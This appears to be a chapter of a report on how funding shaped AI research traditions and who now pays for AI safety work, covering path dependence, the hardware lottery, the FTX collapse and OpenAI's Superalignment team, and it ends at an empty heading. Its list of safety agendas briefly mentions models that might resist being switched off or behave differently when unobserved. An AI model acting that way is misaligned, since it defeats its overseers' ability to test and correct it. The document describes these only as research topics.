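Industry's influence on AI research may now be falling. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but six of the top 100 of 2024. Citations take time to accumulate, so the 2024 figure could change. Secrecy is also a likely cause of the drop, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Companies that pay for their own research don't have to share their methods, as the groups in DARPA's speech contests did.

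### Measuring whether research has narrowed

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested whether AI research was converging on fewer ideas. They used vocabulary to pick out the AI papers among the 1.84 million posted on the preprint server arXiv by August 2020. A program then grouped words that tend to appear together into topics, and they kept 557 of these.

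They measured diversity in three ways. Suppose a field has only three topics: neural networks for images, neural networks for text, and automated theorem proving. The distance between the two network topics is 0.2, and each is 0.8 from theorem proving. The table compares a field that divides its papers equally among the topics with one that devotes 80 percent to images and 10 percent to each of the others.

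| Measure | Calculation | Equal shares | 80%, 10%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 minus the sum of the squared shares | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Rao–Stirling | For each pair of topics, share × share × distance, then add | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Weitzman | Join the nearest topics first and add the distances at each join | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Weitzman measure ignores how many papers each topic has, so it shows only whether alternative topics still exist. The other two measures fall when most researchers work on the same topic.

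Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. The Weitzman measure grew earlier and mostly levelled off too. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of choosing papers, a different topic program, and an equal number of papers from each year. The pattern generally held, though in some versions diversity declined at the end.

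These results show a stall more clearly than a narrowing, but they probably understate how far methods have converged. Neural networks for X-rays and for contracts belong to different topics, so a field can spread to new subjects while everyone adopts the same method. Klinger and colleagues also found that symbolic AI topics lost ground over the period, as did statistical methods other than deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

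The study links companies to narrower research, but the evidence is weaker than its summary suggests. In random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure. The researchers then compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Only five of the 18 estimated differences between companies and other organisations are clearly distinguishable from zero. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford.

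Three of these four universities were ARPA's main AI centres in the 1960s. Their research could be narrow because they have close ties with companies, or because leading departments move quickly to whatever works best. Paper counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Later studies have found a much sharper change in research on language. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted five papers on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2022, and 447 in 2025. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes similar shifts across 77 computer science conferences. Hidden Markov models had taken several years to displace hand-written rules in the same community, even with the support of DARPA's contests.

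Counts like these overstate the loss of variety, since researchers who still work on translation may now describe their papers as being about language models. Stock phrases can also distort word-based measures. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that papers in health and the life sciences had become more alike after 2022, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of the change. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics, while computer science was converging on deep learning and generative AI.

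A researcher interviewed for Work's dissertation compared neural networks to a newly discovered hammer and added, "But most things are not nails." Ten years later, neural networks have turned out to work on many more things than that researcher expected, including text, speech, images, computer code and mathematics. A field that finds such a widely useful method should narrow to some extent.

AI research might narrow too much. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model in which each researcher gains most by improving the dominant technology, even though everyone would be better off if a few people kept an alternative alive. They also cite Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery" for the advantage an idea gains when it happens to suit existing computers. Video-game chips gave neural networks that advantage. Their success then attracted money for better chips, software and data,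 which a rival method could not easily use. This could have locked the field into neural networks, although the history would look the same if they were simply the best method.

### Where the other traditions went

Stanford HAI's classifier labelled about 20,600 of the roughly 258,000 AI papers from 2024 as work on knowledge-based systems and 11,500 as work on logic and reasoning. A paper can have several labels, and some of these papers must also use neural networks, but the numbers are still large for symbolic AI, a tradition that supposedly died.

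Symbolic AI's most prominent role is now in mathematics, where programs called proof checkers accept a proof only if each step follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). The checker confirms that this sum follows from the rules of arithmetic, and would reject 2(*m* + *n* + 1).

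Searching for a proof runs into the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described, but neural networks now do much of the work of narrowing the search, which people once had to program by hand. The networks propose proof steps, and a checker such as Lean, which began at Microsoft Research in 2013, catches the mistakes. Checking a finished proof takes far less work than searching for one. People still have to read the formal statement, because the checker can't verify that it means what the mathematician intended.

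Proof checkers had survived outside mainstream AI because engineers used them to check chips and software for errors. Their return resembles that of neural networks, which also survived in other departments until developments elsewhere made them more useful.

Symbolic AI also received generous funding after the 1980s, for example through the Semantic Web. In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and his colleagues proposed that websites should state facts in a form that programs could reason with. A clinic's page might state that Dr Lee is a dentist who works on Tuesdays, and a shared vocabulary might add that every dentist is a health professional. A program looking for a health professional on a Tuesday could then find Dr Lee, even if the page never used the phrase "health professional". DARPA paid for one of the first languages for writing such facts, and the European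 Union funded many research projects.

Semantic Web research boomed between 2000 and 2010 and then faded from view. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, examined 16 published illustrations of AI's history. These generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentions the Semantic Web. The computing profession's standard classification lists it under information systems instead of AI. Hyvönen works on the Semantic Web and so has a reason to want it remembered, but the illustrations do omit it.

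The Semantic Web probably faded for much the same reason as expert systems. People had to write the facts and keep them current, and a website's owner gained little from doing so until many others had done the same. Language models can now extract much of this information from ordinary pages. Funding supported another decade of symbolic work, which produced useful standards and databases but did not remove the labor of writing knowledge by hand.

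Probabilistic AI is harder to find because much of it has been absorbed into other work. Statisticians use Bayesian methods to forecast elections and epidemics, usually without calling this AI. The tradition also survives in neural networks, its rival. A large language model estimates the probability of the next word, as IBM's speech recognizers did with word counts. Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher known for probabilistic models of the mind, once said that he looked to back-propagation for inspiration, because computers had taken decades to become powerful enough for it. He thought his own work might need "another couple decades".

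In robotics, neural networks now do much of the work that Brooks gave to hand-built behaviours. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose neural networks to control robots, raised $600 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $5.6 billion. Many robots still run a fast, simple controller beneath the learned model, much like the hybrid systems of the 1990s, because a robot that slips has to catch itself before a large network can finish its calculation.

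### The argument over a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more for companies than the companies' future earnings justify. Nobody knows those earnings in advance, so the argument in 2026 is about which current figures best predict them.

People who suspect an AI bubble can point to how fast investment has grown and how concentrated it is. Private investors made 28 AI deals worth more than $1 billion each in 2025, up from 15 the year before, according to Stanford HAI. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first round at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product.

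Some commitments depend on growth that has not happened yet. OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion for computing over five years from 2027, or $60 billion a year on average. In early 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year.

Businesses have also been slow to adopt AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, for each business function, about two thirds or more of respondents reported no use of agents. Investors have been excited about agents before. In 1996 one researcher warned that companies that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", but conceded three years later that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that this proves nothing about today's agents, since neural networks also disappointed people several times before they succeeded.

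The best evidence against a bubble is that customers are paying. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $44 billion a year in early 2026, compared with the $23 billion they spent on computing in 2025. This comparison makes their finances look better than they are, because it uses recent sales but the previous year's costs, and leaves out salaries. Still, expert systems never had sales close to this scale. In the McKinsey survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

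In early 2026, economists asked 2,000 people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers imply that American users get $172 billion of value a year beyond what they pay. The average answer was $125 but the median was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total.

This finding does little to reassure investors, because the value goes to users. The economist William Nordhaus earlier estimated that innovators keep only about 3 percent of the benefits of major technologies. If competition keeps prices low, AI could be as useful as its supporters believe and still lose its investors a great deal of money.

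AI research has already survived one large drop in investment. Corporate investment in AI fell 44 percent, from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. Over the same period, the number of new AI PhDs entering jobs in the United States and Canada rose from 281 to 388, and the chatbot boom began. However, the largest technology companies pay for much of their research from their own profits, which these investment totals exclude. The big cloud providers have more than doubled their yearly capital spending since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the 2021 to 2023 decline does not show what would happen to research if those companies also cut back.

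## Did money or merit decide?

Neural networks may dominate AI because they are the best method, or because early advantages brought them more money, chips and researchers. Economists have studied the same question in other technologies, such as railways. According to Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, the railway pioneer George Stephenson took the gauge, or track width, of his lines from the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Later railways copied it so that their trains could run on existing lines. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge.

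### How early luck can last

The simplest model of path dependence is an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. This is what happens if the first three draws are red:

| Stage | Red balls | Blue balls | Chance that the next draw is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After one red draw | 2 | 1 | 67% |
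| After two | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| After three | 4 | 1 | 80% |

An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. The first three draws are all red one time in four, and after that blue has only about a 6 percent chance of ending up with the larger share in the long run. The same run of reds matters little once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, because it raises red's share to just 51.5 percent. In AI, a ball could stand for a laboratory that trains students in its own method, and the early draws could stand for an agency's first few grants.

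In the urn, the two colours are equally good and both survive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, presents a model in which one option drives out the other. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it.

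In Puffert's numerical example, a user who likes A gets a value of 10 from A and 8 from B before anyone has adopted either. A user who likes B gets the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who like B do better with A, so all later users choose A. Until then, each new user is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. One technology will eventually lead by more than 20, after about 440 users on average, but nobody can predict which. Arthur therefore warned historians not to assume that a technology won because it was superior, since it may have become superior because people used it.

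Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) also describes a case in which the worse technology always wins. All users have the same tastes. Technology A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next user, and nobody ever tries B. Yet if the first hundred users had all chosen B, they would have received a total value of 1,885 instead of 1,495. A sponsor could have persuaded them to choose B by paying the first 20 users a total of 63.

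Critics of ARPA have something close to that example in mind. Symbolic programs gave results quickly, while neural networks first needed a long investment that no sponsor paid for. But the sponsor in the example knows the numbers in advance, and no official in 1965 had anything like them.

### How often does the worse option win?

The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made foresight central to their criticism of Arthur. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that an early choice may persist without doing any harm, or may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They accept that both are common, but they doubt "third-degree" path dependence, in which people had the knowledge and the means to choose something better but didn't. Anyone who could see B's potential would have a reason to promote it, for example by selling it cheaply at first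 and raising the price later.

The most famous supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard, which is said to have locked out a faster layout by August Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak himself had supervised a navy study cited as proof that his layout was better. Puffert accepts that retraining typists would not pay, although he reports an estimate that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. His stronger example is Britain's small coal wagons. According to one study, larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent, but the small ones had many owners and stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and mines.

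So proven cases are rare, at least in markets, but research funding is not much like a market. Nobody owned the idea of a neural network, so nobody could subsidise its early users and collect the profits later. In a 1998 survey also called *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis concede that economists know less about choices outside markets, where people can't easily profit from offering a better option.

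The nuclear reactor is a closer comparison for AI. Puffert summarises an argument by the economist Robin Cowan that the standard "light-water" design, adapted from submarines, won because its backers were in a hurry to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice for each new reactor. Cowan thinks other designs might have been better with the same amount of development, but they never received it, so nobody can be sure.

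### Three tests

For money to have chosen the winner in AI, an alternative must have existed, something other than results must have decided against it, and the decision must have had lasting consequences. This gives three questions to ask about each tradition:

1. Was a rival workable at the time? If only one approach worked, sponsors had no real choice.
2. Did funders act for reasons other than results? A sponsor who rewards the better results adds to the effect of merit.
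3. Did the effect last after the money returned? If a tradition recovers once it has support again, the lack of money delayed it but did not defeat it.

| Tradition and event | Workable rival? | Reasons other than results? | Lasting effect? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI: ARPA's large grants from 1962 | Partly: perceptrons learned simple tasks, but nobody could train a second layer | Partly: Licklider had ties to MIT, but symbolic groups already had impressive programs | For some 20 years, through textbooks and university posts | Money widened a lead that began with results |
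| Expert systems: the boom of the 1980s | Yes: relational databases for business, and later Bayesian networks for uncertain reasoning | Yes: fear of Japan | No: most commercial systems were out of use by 1992 | Money enlarged the boom but could not sustain it |
| Probabilistic methods: the end of DARPA's speech programme in 1976 | Yes: Dragon worked, though slowly | Probably: Harpy had met its targets | No: a hidden Markov model won DARPA's first contest in 1987 | Money delayed the method and moved it to IBM |
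| Behaviour-based robotics: no large cut | Yes: hybrid robots with memory and planning did more | No sign of any | No cut to recover from | Results decided |
| Neural networks: the lack of support in the 1970s | Yes, for small tasks: Werbos had worked out how to train hidden units | Probably: experts had dismissed the approach without proof | No: the field grew about sixfold from 1986 to 1988, before most federal money arrived | Money and reputation delayed the revival |

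No tradition meets all three conditions. Neural networks in the 1970s come closest, because a better training method existed and its inventor could not get support. But the field revived when others found the same method, without first getting DARPA funding. Symbolic AI had the longest-lasting advantage, but three well-equipped groups working on its rival, neural networks, had got stuck, so ARPA would have needed a great deal of faith to back them instead.

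The answers about funders' motives are the least certain, because much of the evidence comes from officials defending their decisions and from researchers who lost grants, often speaking many years later.

The choice of cases also favours merit. All five are well known because they survived in some form or had a period of great success. An approach that lost its only sponsor in 1965 and never came back would be the best evidence for lock-in, but hardly anyone would remember it. Arthur expected history to contain a "fossil record" of such technologies, which with equal development would have been as good as the winners or better. Nobody has searched carefully for one in AI. The table therefore shows that money did not permanently defeat any of the major traditions, but it can't rule out that money defeated a good idea.

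The third question cannot settle anything about neural networks since 2012 either, because the money has not left. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) argues that machine learning is extremely path dependent. Researchers have spent enormous amounts of time building software for neural networks and learning how to make them work, and each use of the method makes the next one easier. Klinger and colleagues describe lock-in as a process that ends in regret, when the full drawbacks of the dominant design become clear. Switching to another method would be hard, but there is little sign of regret so far, since neural networks keep improving.

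### The hardware lottery

The available computers, rather than sponsors, may have determined which research traditions survived, an idea Hooker (2020) calls the "hardware lottery". She argues that an idea poorly suited to the available hardware and software looks like a failure, and researchers may abandon it for decades. Her main example is neural networks, which made little progress for decades while languages such as LISP and Prolog made symbolic programs easier to write.

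Graphics chips speed up neural networks much more than symbolic programs. Most of a neural network's multiplications do not depend on one another, so a graphics chip can do many at once. In a symbolic program, each step usually depends on the result of the one before.

Hooker's explanation fits the events of 2012 better than any explanation based on funding, since no AI sponsor planned for video games to produce the right chip. It also weakens the case for merit, because it implies that methods were judged by how well they worked on the machines that happened to exist.

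Still, suitable hardware has not been enough to make a method win. Symbolic AI briefly had its own chips in the Lisp machines of the 1980s, and expert systems declined anyway. By 2008 researchers had also used graphics chips to train support vector machines, a learning method that competed with neural networks, but neural networks gained far more from the extra computing.

The lottery probably matters more now than in the 1980s, when most researchers used general-purpose computers. Companies now design chips specifically for the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. On its blog, SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, calls an idea that needs a different kind of computation "at best a high-risk long shot".

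### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years the most effective AI methods have been general ones that make use of more computation. The cost of computing has fallen exponentially, but researchers usually work as if their computers will never get faster. If computing power stays fixed, the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge, and this helps for the length of a project. A little later, much more computing is available, and a general method overtakes the hand-improved one.

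Speech recognition followed this pattern closely. Cyc, with some 30 million hand-written rules, took the opposite approach. If Sutton is right, sponsors could slow the winning methods down or speed them up, but those methods would have won anyway as computing got cheaper.

However, some general methods benefit very little from extra computing. In the standard example, Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, even a vastly faster computer can search only slightly further. Researchers discovered that neural networks improve steadily with more computing and data, but a funder in 1970 could not have deduced this from the price of computers. Successful networks also contain some human knowledge. LeCun designed his digit reader to share weights across the image because he knew that a stroke looks the same wherever it appears.

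Sutton's time scale is also too short for back-propagation. He writes that the extra computing arrives slightly later than a typical project ends, but back-propagation was in wide use by 1986 and did not take over computer vision until 2012. By comparison, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was planned for ten years. Somebody had to pay people for 26 years to keep working on a method that was not yet winning, and falling computer prices did not guarantee that anyone would.

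### Could money have made neural networks work earlier?

Yovits defended ONR's refusal to pay for a giant perceptron by saying the hardware did not exist. Estimates of how much computing researchers used at different times let us check how far this was true. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems and estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed to train most of them. Before 2010, the number of operations doubled about every 21 months.

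The table shows three dates from their trend lines. The last column gives the training time on a computer that does 400,000 operations a second. At that speed, the typical job of 1986 would take 12 hours, as long as NETtalk, the pronunciation network, took.

| Year | Operations to train a typical milestone system | Time at 400,000 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 700,000 | 2 seconds |
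| 1986 | 17 billion | 12 hours |
| 2012 | 100,000 trillion | 8,000 years |

The trend before 2010 is based on only 19 systems, so the first two figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The gaps between the rows are far larger than that. Training took about 25,000 times as much computing in 1986 as in 1960, and about 6 million times as much in 2012 as in 1986.

Yovits was only partly right about the 1960s. A large computer of the early 1960s could do perhaps 100,000 operations a second, so it could have trained a network of NETtalk's size in about two days, if its memory could hold the weights. That was a long time on an expensive shared machine, but a reasonable request from a laboratory with good access to one. The symbolic groups had such access, but most neural network groups did not. Both limited computing and the missing training rule were therefore obstacles to small demonstrations.

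No amount of funding in 1986 could have produced the results of 2012. A thousand of the computers in the table would have needed eight years for one training run, and researchers normally need many runs to get a network right. Better methods would have helped. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), researchers in 2019 could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the computing it had used in 2012. But even with the methods of 2019, a researcher in 1986 would have needed about 180 years on one machine, as well as a million labelled photographs that nobody had.

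Between these extremes, money could have made a difference. Sevilla and colleagues measured the computing power researchers actually used, which depends on budgets as well as chips. At the pace of progress before 2010, a project with a hundred times the usual computing power would have been about 12 years ahead of the trend. Around 2015, large companies began spending on that scale, training systems with 10 to 100 times more computing power than others of the time. A sponsor in the 1990s could in principle have done the same for speech or handwriting, where large sets of examples already existed. No sponsor did, understandably, since several cheaper methods were scoring about as well.

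### What money decided

Merit played a substantial part in deciding which tradition won. Sponsors mostly backed approaches that were producing results, and when they did not, as with expert systems after 1983, the extra money failed to keep the favoured approach in front. Neural networks took the lead in a public contest, using chips that anyone could buy, after decades in which AI's sponsors gave other methods more support.

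The narrower claim that funding influenced when and where each tradition advanced, and who did the work, still holds. Timing is the easiest of these effects to estimate. DARPA may have learned how strong hidden Markov models were as much as 11 years late, although the method itself was delayed less because IBM kept working on it. The lack of support for Werbos may have delayed back-propagation by about ten years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened with different funding. The second is less certain because Werbos would still have had to persuade other researchers to try the method.

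Funding's effect on where research was done, and by whom, is easier to document. Statistical speech recognition developed at IBM instead of Carnegie Mellon, and neural network research moved into psychology, physics and electrical engineering departments, and later to Canada. Charles Rosen's engineers at SRI switched to symbolic AI. Sponsors also indirectly influenced the textbooks, since the laboratories they favoured trained the people who wrote them.

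A delay of ten or fifteen years is short in the history of a science, but it can take up most of a researcher's career. Rosenblatt died 15 years before the 1986 paper that solved the problem he had struggled with.

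## Who pays for AI safety research, and the shocks it has had

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems, especially future systems that might act against their builders' intentions. It is much younger and smaller than the four traditions, and a few philanthropists pay for most of the work done outside AI companies. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which gifts do the most good, spent about $40 million on it in 2019, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. In 2025 the field's main philanthropic funders gave about $566 million.

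The field has many research agendas, but five broad ones matter most here:

- Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a neural network to work out how it reaches its answers.
- Researchers on alignment training methods change how a model learns so that it does what its developers intend, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer.
- Theorists of agents use mathematics to study how any goal-directed system would reason, including whether it would let people switch it off.
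- Evaluators test what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, and whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved.
- Governance researchers design laws, treaties and company rules for AI.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 narrower directions through 323 events since 2005, found that money and research attention usually arrive years apart. The size of a grant is therefore weak evidence of whether an agenda is active or dying.

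### The funders

The most useful public list of AI safety funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a platform where researchers post proposals and donors fund them. The table's figures are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast of grants committed |
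| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in recruitment material, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its stated maximum for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Expected payments from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
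| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supplied 72 percent of the 2025 total, close to the 75 percent of American AI funding that ARPA supplied in the decade from 1964. It is expected to supply 54 percent in 2026, or 62 percent excluding the OpenAI Foundation, whose money comes from an AI company.

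The measure of balance that Klinger and colleagues applied to research topics can also be applied to funders. It gives 0.46 for 2025, slightly less than two equal funders would produce, and 0.67 for 2026, the same as three equal funders. Funding is slightly more concentrated than these figures indicate, because some of the money in other rows of the table also comes from Moskovitz, including $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round.

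The 2026 column is much less reliable than the 2025 one. Coefficient Giving's head of safety grantmaking reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, a narrower count than Manifund's, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. But a commitment can cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. So the money researchers can spend in 2026 has grown less than the totals suggest.

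The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, but by November it had not published a list of them.

### Governments and companies

Government money is harder to add up. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised a budget of about £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million, which pays for its own staff and testing as well as outside research. Including that budget would lower Coefficient's share to about 62 percent in 2025 and 51 percent in 2026. Counting smaller government grants would lower it a little further.

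The UK AI Security Institute also leads the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for outside researchers. The institute reports that the fund has grown from £15 million in July 2025 to £27 million and has chosen its first 60 grantees. Its partners include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so some of the money comes from companies. CIFAR, which supported neural network research from 2004, has joined too. Justine Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects that CIFAR is backing.

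The AI companies do much of the safety research themselves but don't publish what it costs. Even a small share of their budgets could exceed what philanthropists give. One percent of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025 would be $163 million, more than every funder in the table except Coefficient gave that year.

Companies also support some outside safety research. In October 2026 Nvidia promised five years of computing, which it valued at $250 million, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. An older fund of at least $10 million, run by the leading AI companies' joint forum, appears to be winding down.

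An organisation with several funders can still depend on the largest. The research organisation FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all on Manifund's list. A laboratory with three such sponsors is safer than Rosenblatt was, but if Coefficient changed its mind, the other funders could still face more applicants than they could support.

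### The FTX Future Fund

The worst shock so far involved the Future Fund and was unrelated to the field's results. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022. Its staff planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to AI safety and other causes that affect the long-term future. By the end of June they had committed about $132 million.

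FTX failed in November because it could not return its customers' deposits. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. The company filed for bankruptcy the next day. People who had left jobs or hired assistants because they expected a grant now had no funding, and others had to worry about money they had already received.

American bankruptcy law lets the estate of a failed company recover payments from the two years before the failure if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got no fair value in return. Gifts to charities are easy to challenge because donors get nothing they could sell. A laboratory could face a demand for the full amount of a gift even after spending it on salaries.

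FTX's bankruptcy estate pursued several recipients. Effective Ventures, a group of charities at the centre of the effective altruism movement, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything its two main charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate's lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARPA never asked for past grants back when it cut a programme, so for some recipients the FTX collapse was worse than a cancelled contract.

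The collapse left Open Philanthropy as the one dominant funder. It paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it reconsidered how far its money would have to stretch, then invited applications from people the collapse had affected. Some projects survived on its grants, but they had to meet the standards of a funder that now had much less competition.

Lasting damage from FTX's bankruptcy is hard to find in the totals. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, and the attention that followed brought new researchers, donors and governments into AI safety, so nobody can separate the two effects. The people who lost their grants in November 2022 had no way of knowing that more money was coming, and some may have left the field for good.

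FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The estate sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors, and the shares later became far more valuable. Bankman-Fried's wealth thus supported safety research through this investment as well as through gifts, which the estate tried to recover.

### A donor leaves some causes

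In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would stop supporting several smaller causes. These included research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, and some projects connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong. Moskovitz explained that grants used up his attention and reputation as well as his money.

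The main safety programme did not lose funding, and its commitments doubled the following year. But a particular agenda can lose nearly all its funding even when the total doubles. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, had to seek money from other donors and from its readers.

Other funders took over part of this work. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists the welfare of AI systems among its interests. Longview ran a private fund for digital minds, although Manifund found that the fund's web page no longer worked.

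In 2026 Moskovitz returned by another route, as a funder of the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking scheme announced by the head of Lightcone Infrastructure. He had tentatively offered it about $5 million. Evaluators recommend the grants, and he is one of several donors, which may make the harm to his reputation easier to bear.

Small grants to individuals went through a less noticed crisis. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund that helped many people start in AI safety, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026 and was replaced by a new fund with one full-time employee. By then BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had begun making small grants on a larger scale. Manifund counted 1,276 of them by November, worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. First-time applicants probably had better chances in 2026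 than in 2025, but they had to know to apply somewhere new.

Another philanthropy, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, more than Schmidt Sciences and Manifund together gave in 2025. The money seems never to have arrived. Such failures attract less notice than a bankruptcy because nobody has to return any money.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, one of the students behind AlexNet, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The company also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, with help from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

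Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received its promised share of computing power. Former staff had grievances, but OpenAI did not publish figures on how much the team had used.

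This happened while OpenAI was growing quickly, so a general shortage was not the cause. The team's support depended on a promise inside the company that nobody outside could enforce, whereas a philanthropist's grantees at least have a written agreement.

The researchers did fairly well. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead similar work. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that September. OpenAI continued its alignment research under other managers. The agenda survived because rival companies wanted the same people, much as speech recognition survived because IBM wanted it when DARPA did not. Researchers developing theories of agents that no company could use would have had fewer job options.

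Leopold Aschenbrenner went through two of these shocks. He worked at the Future Fund when it collapsed, then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which dissolved about a month after OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Avital Balwit, who also worked at the Future Fund, moved to Anthropic.

### The American institute changes its name

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the successor to the bureau that had helped DARPA run its speech contests. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, a small sum even by the philanthropies' standards. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after a new administration took office, and later joined Anthropic.

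In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and officials presented the change as a move away from regulation. The new centre was to concentrate on national security risks, voluntary standards and the assessment of foreign AI systems.

The institute's testing work continued, however, so this was more a change of purpose than a closure. The centre now helps with AI Forge, a programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation that pays for university research on interpretability, control and robustness. Awards are about $1.5 million for one year. Sixty years after it started backing symbolic AI, DARPA is paying for research into how neural networks work, though a single Coefficient grant can be more than a hundred times the size of one of these awards.

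Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name may reflect a different political climate, but Britain's support for outside alignment research has grown since then.

### A possible boom

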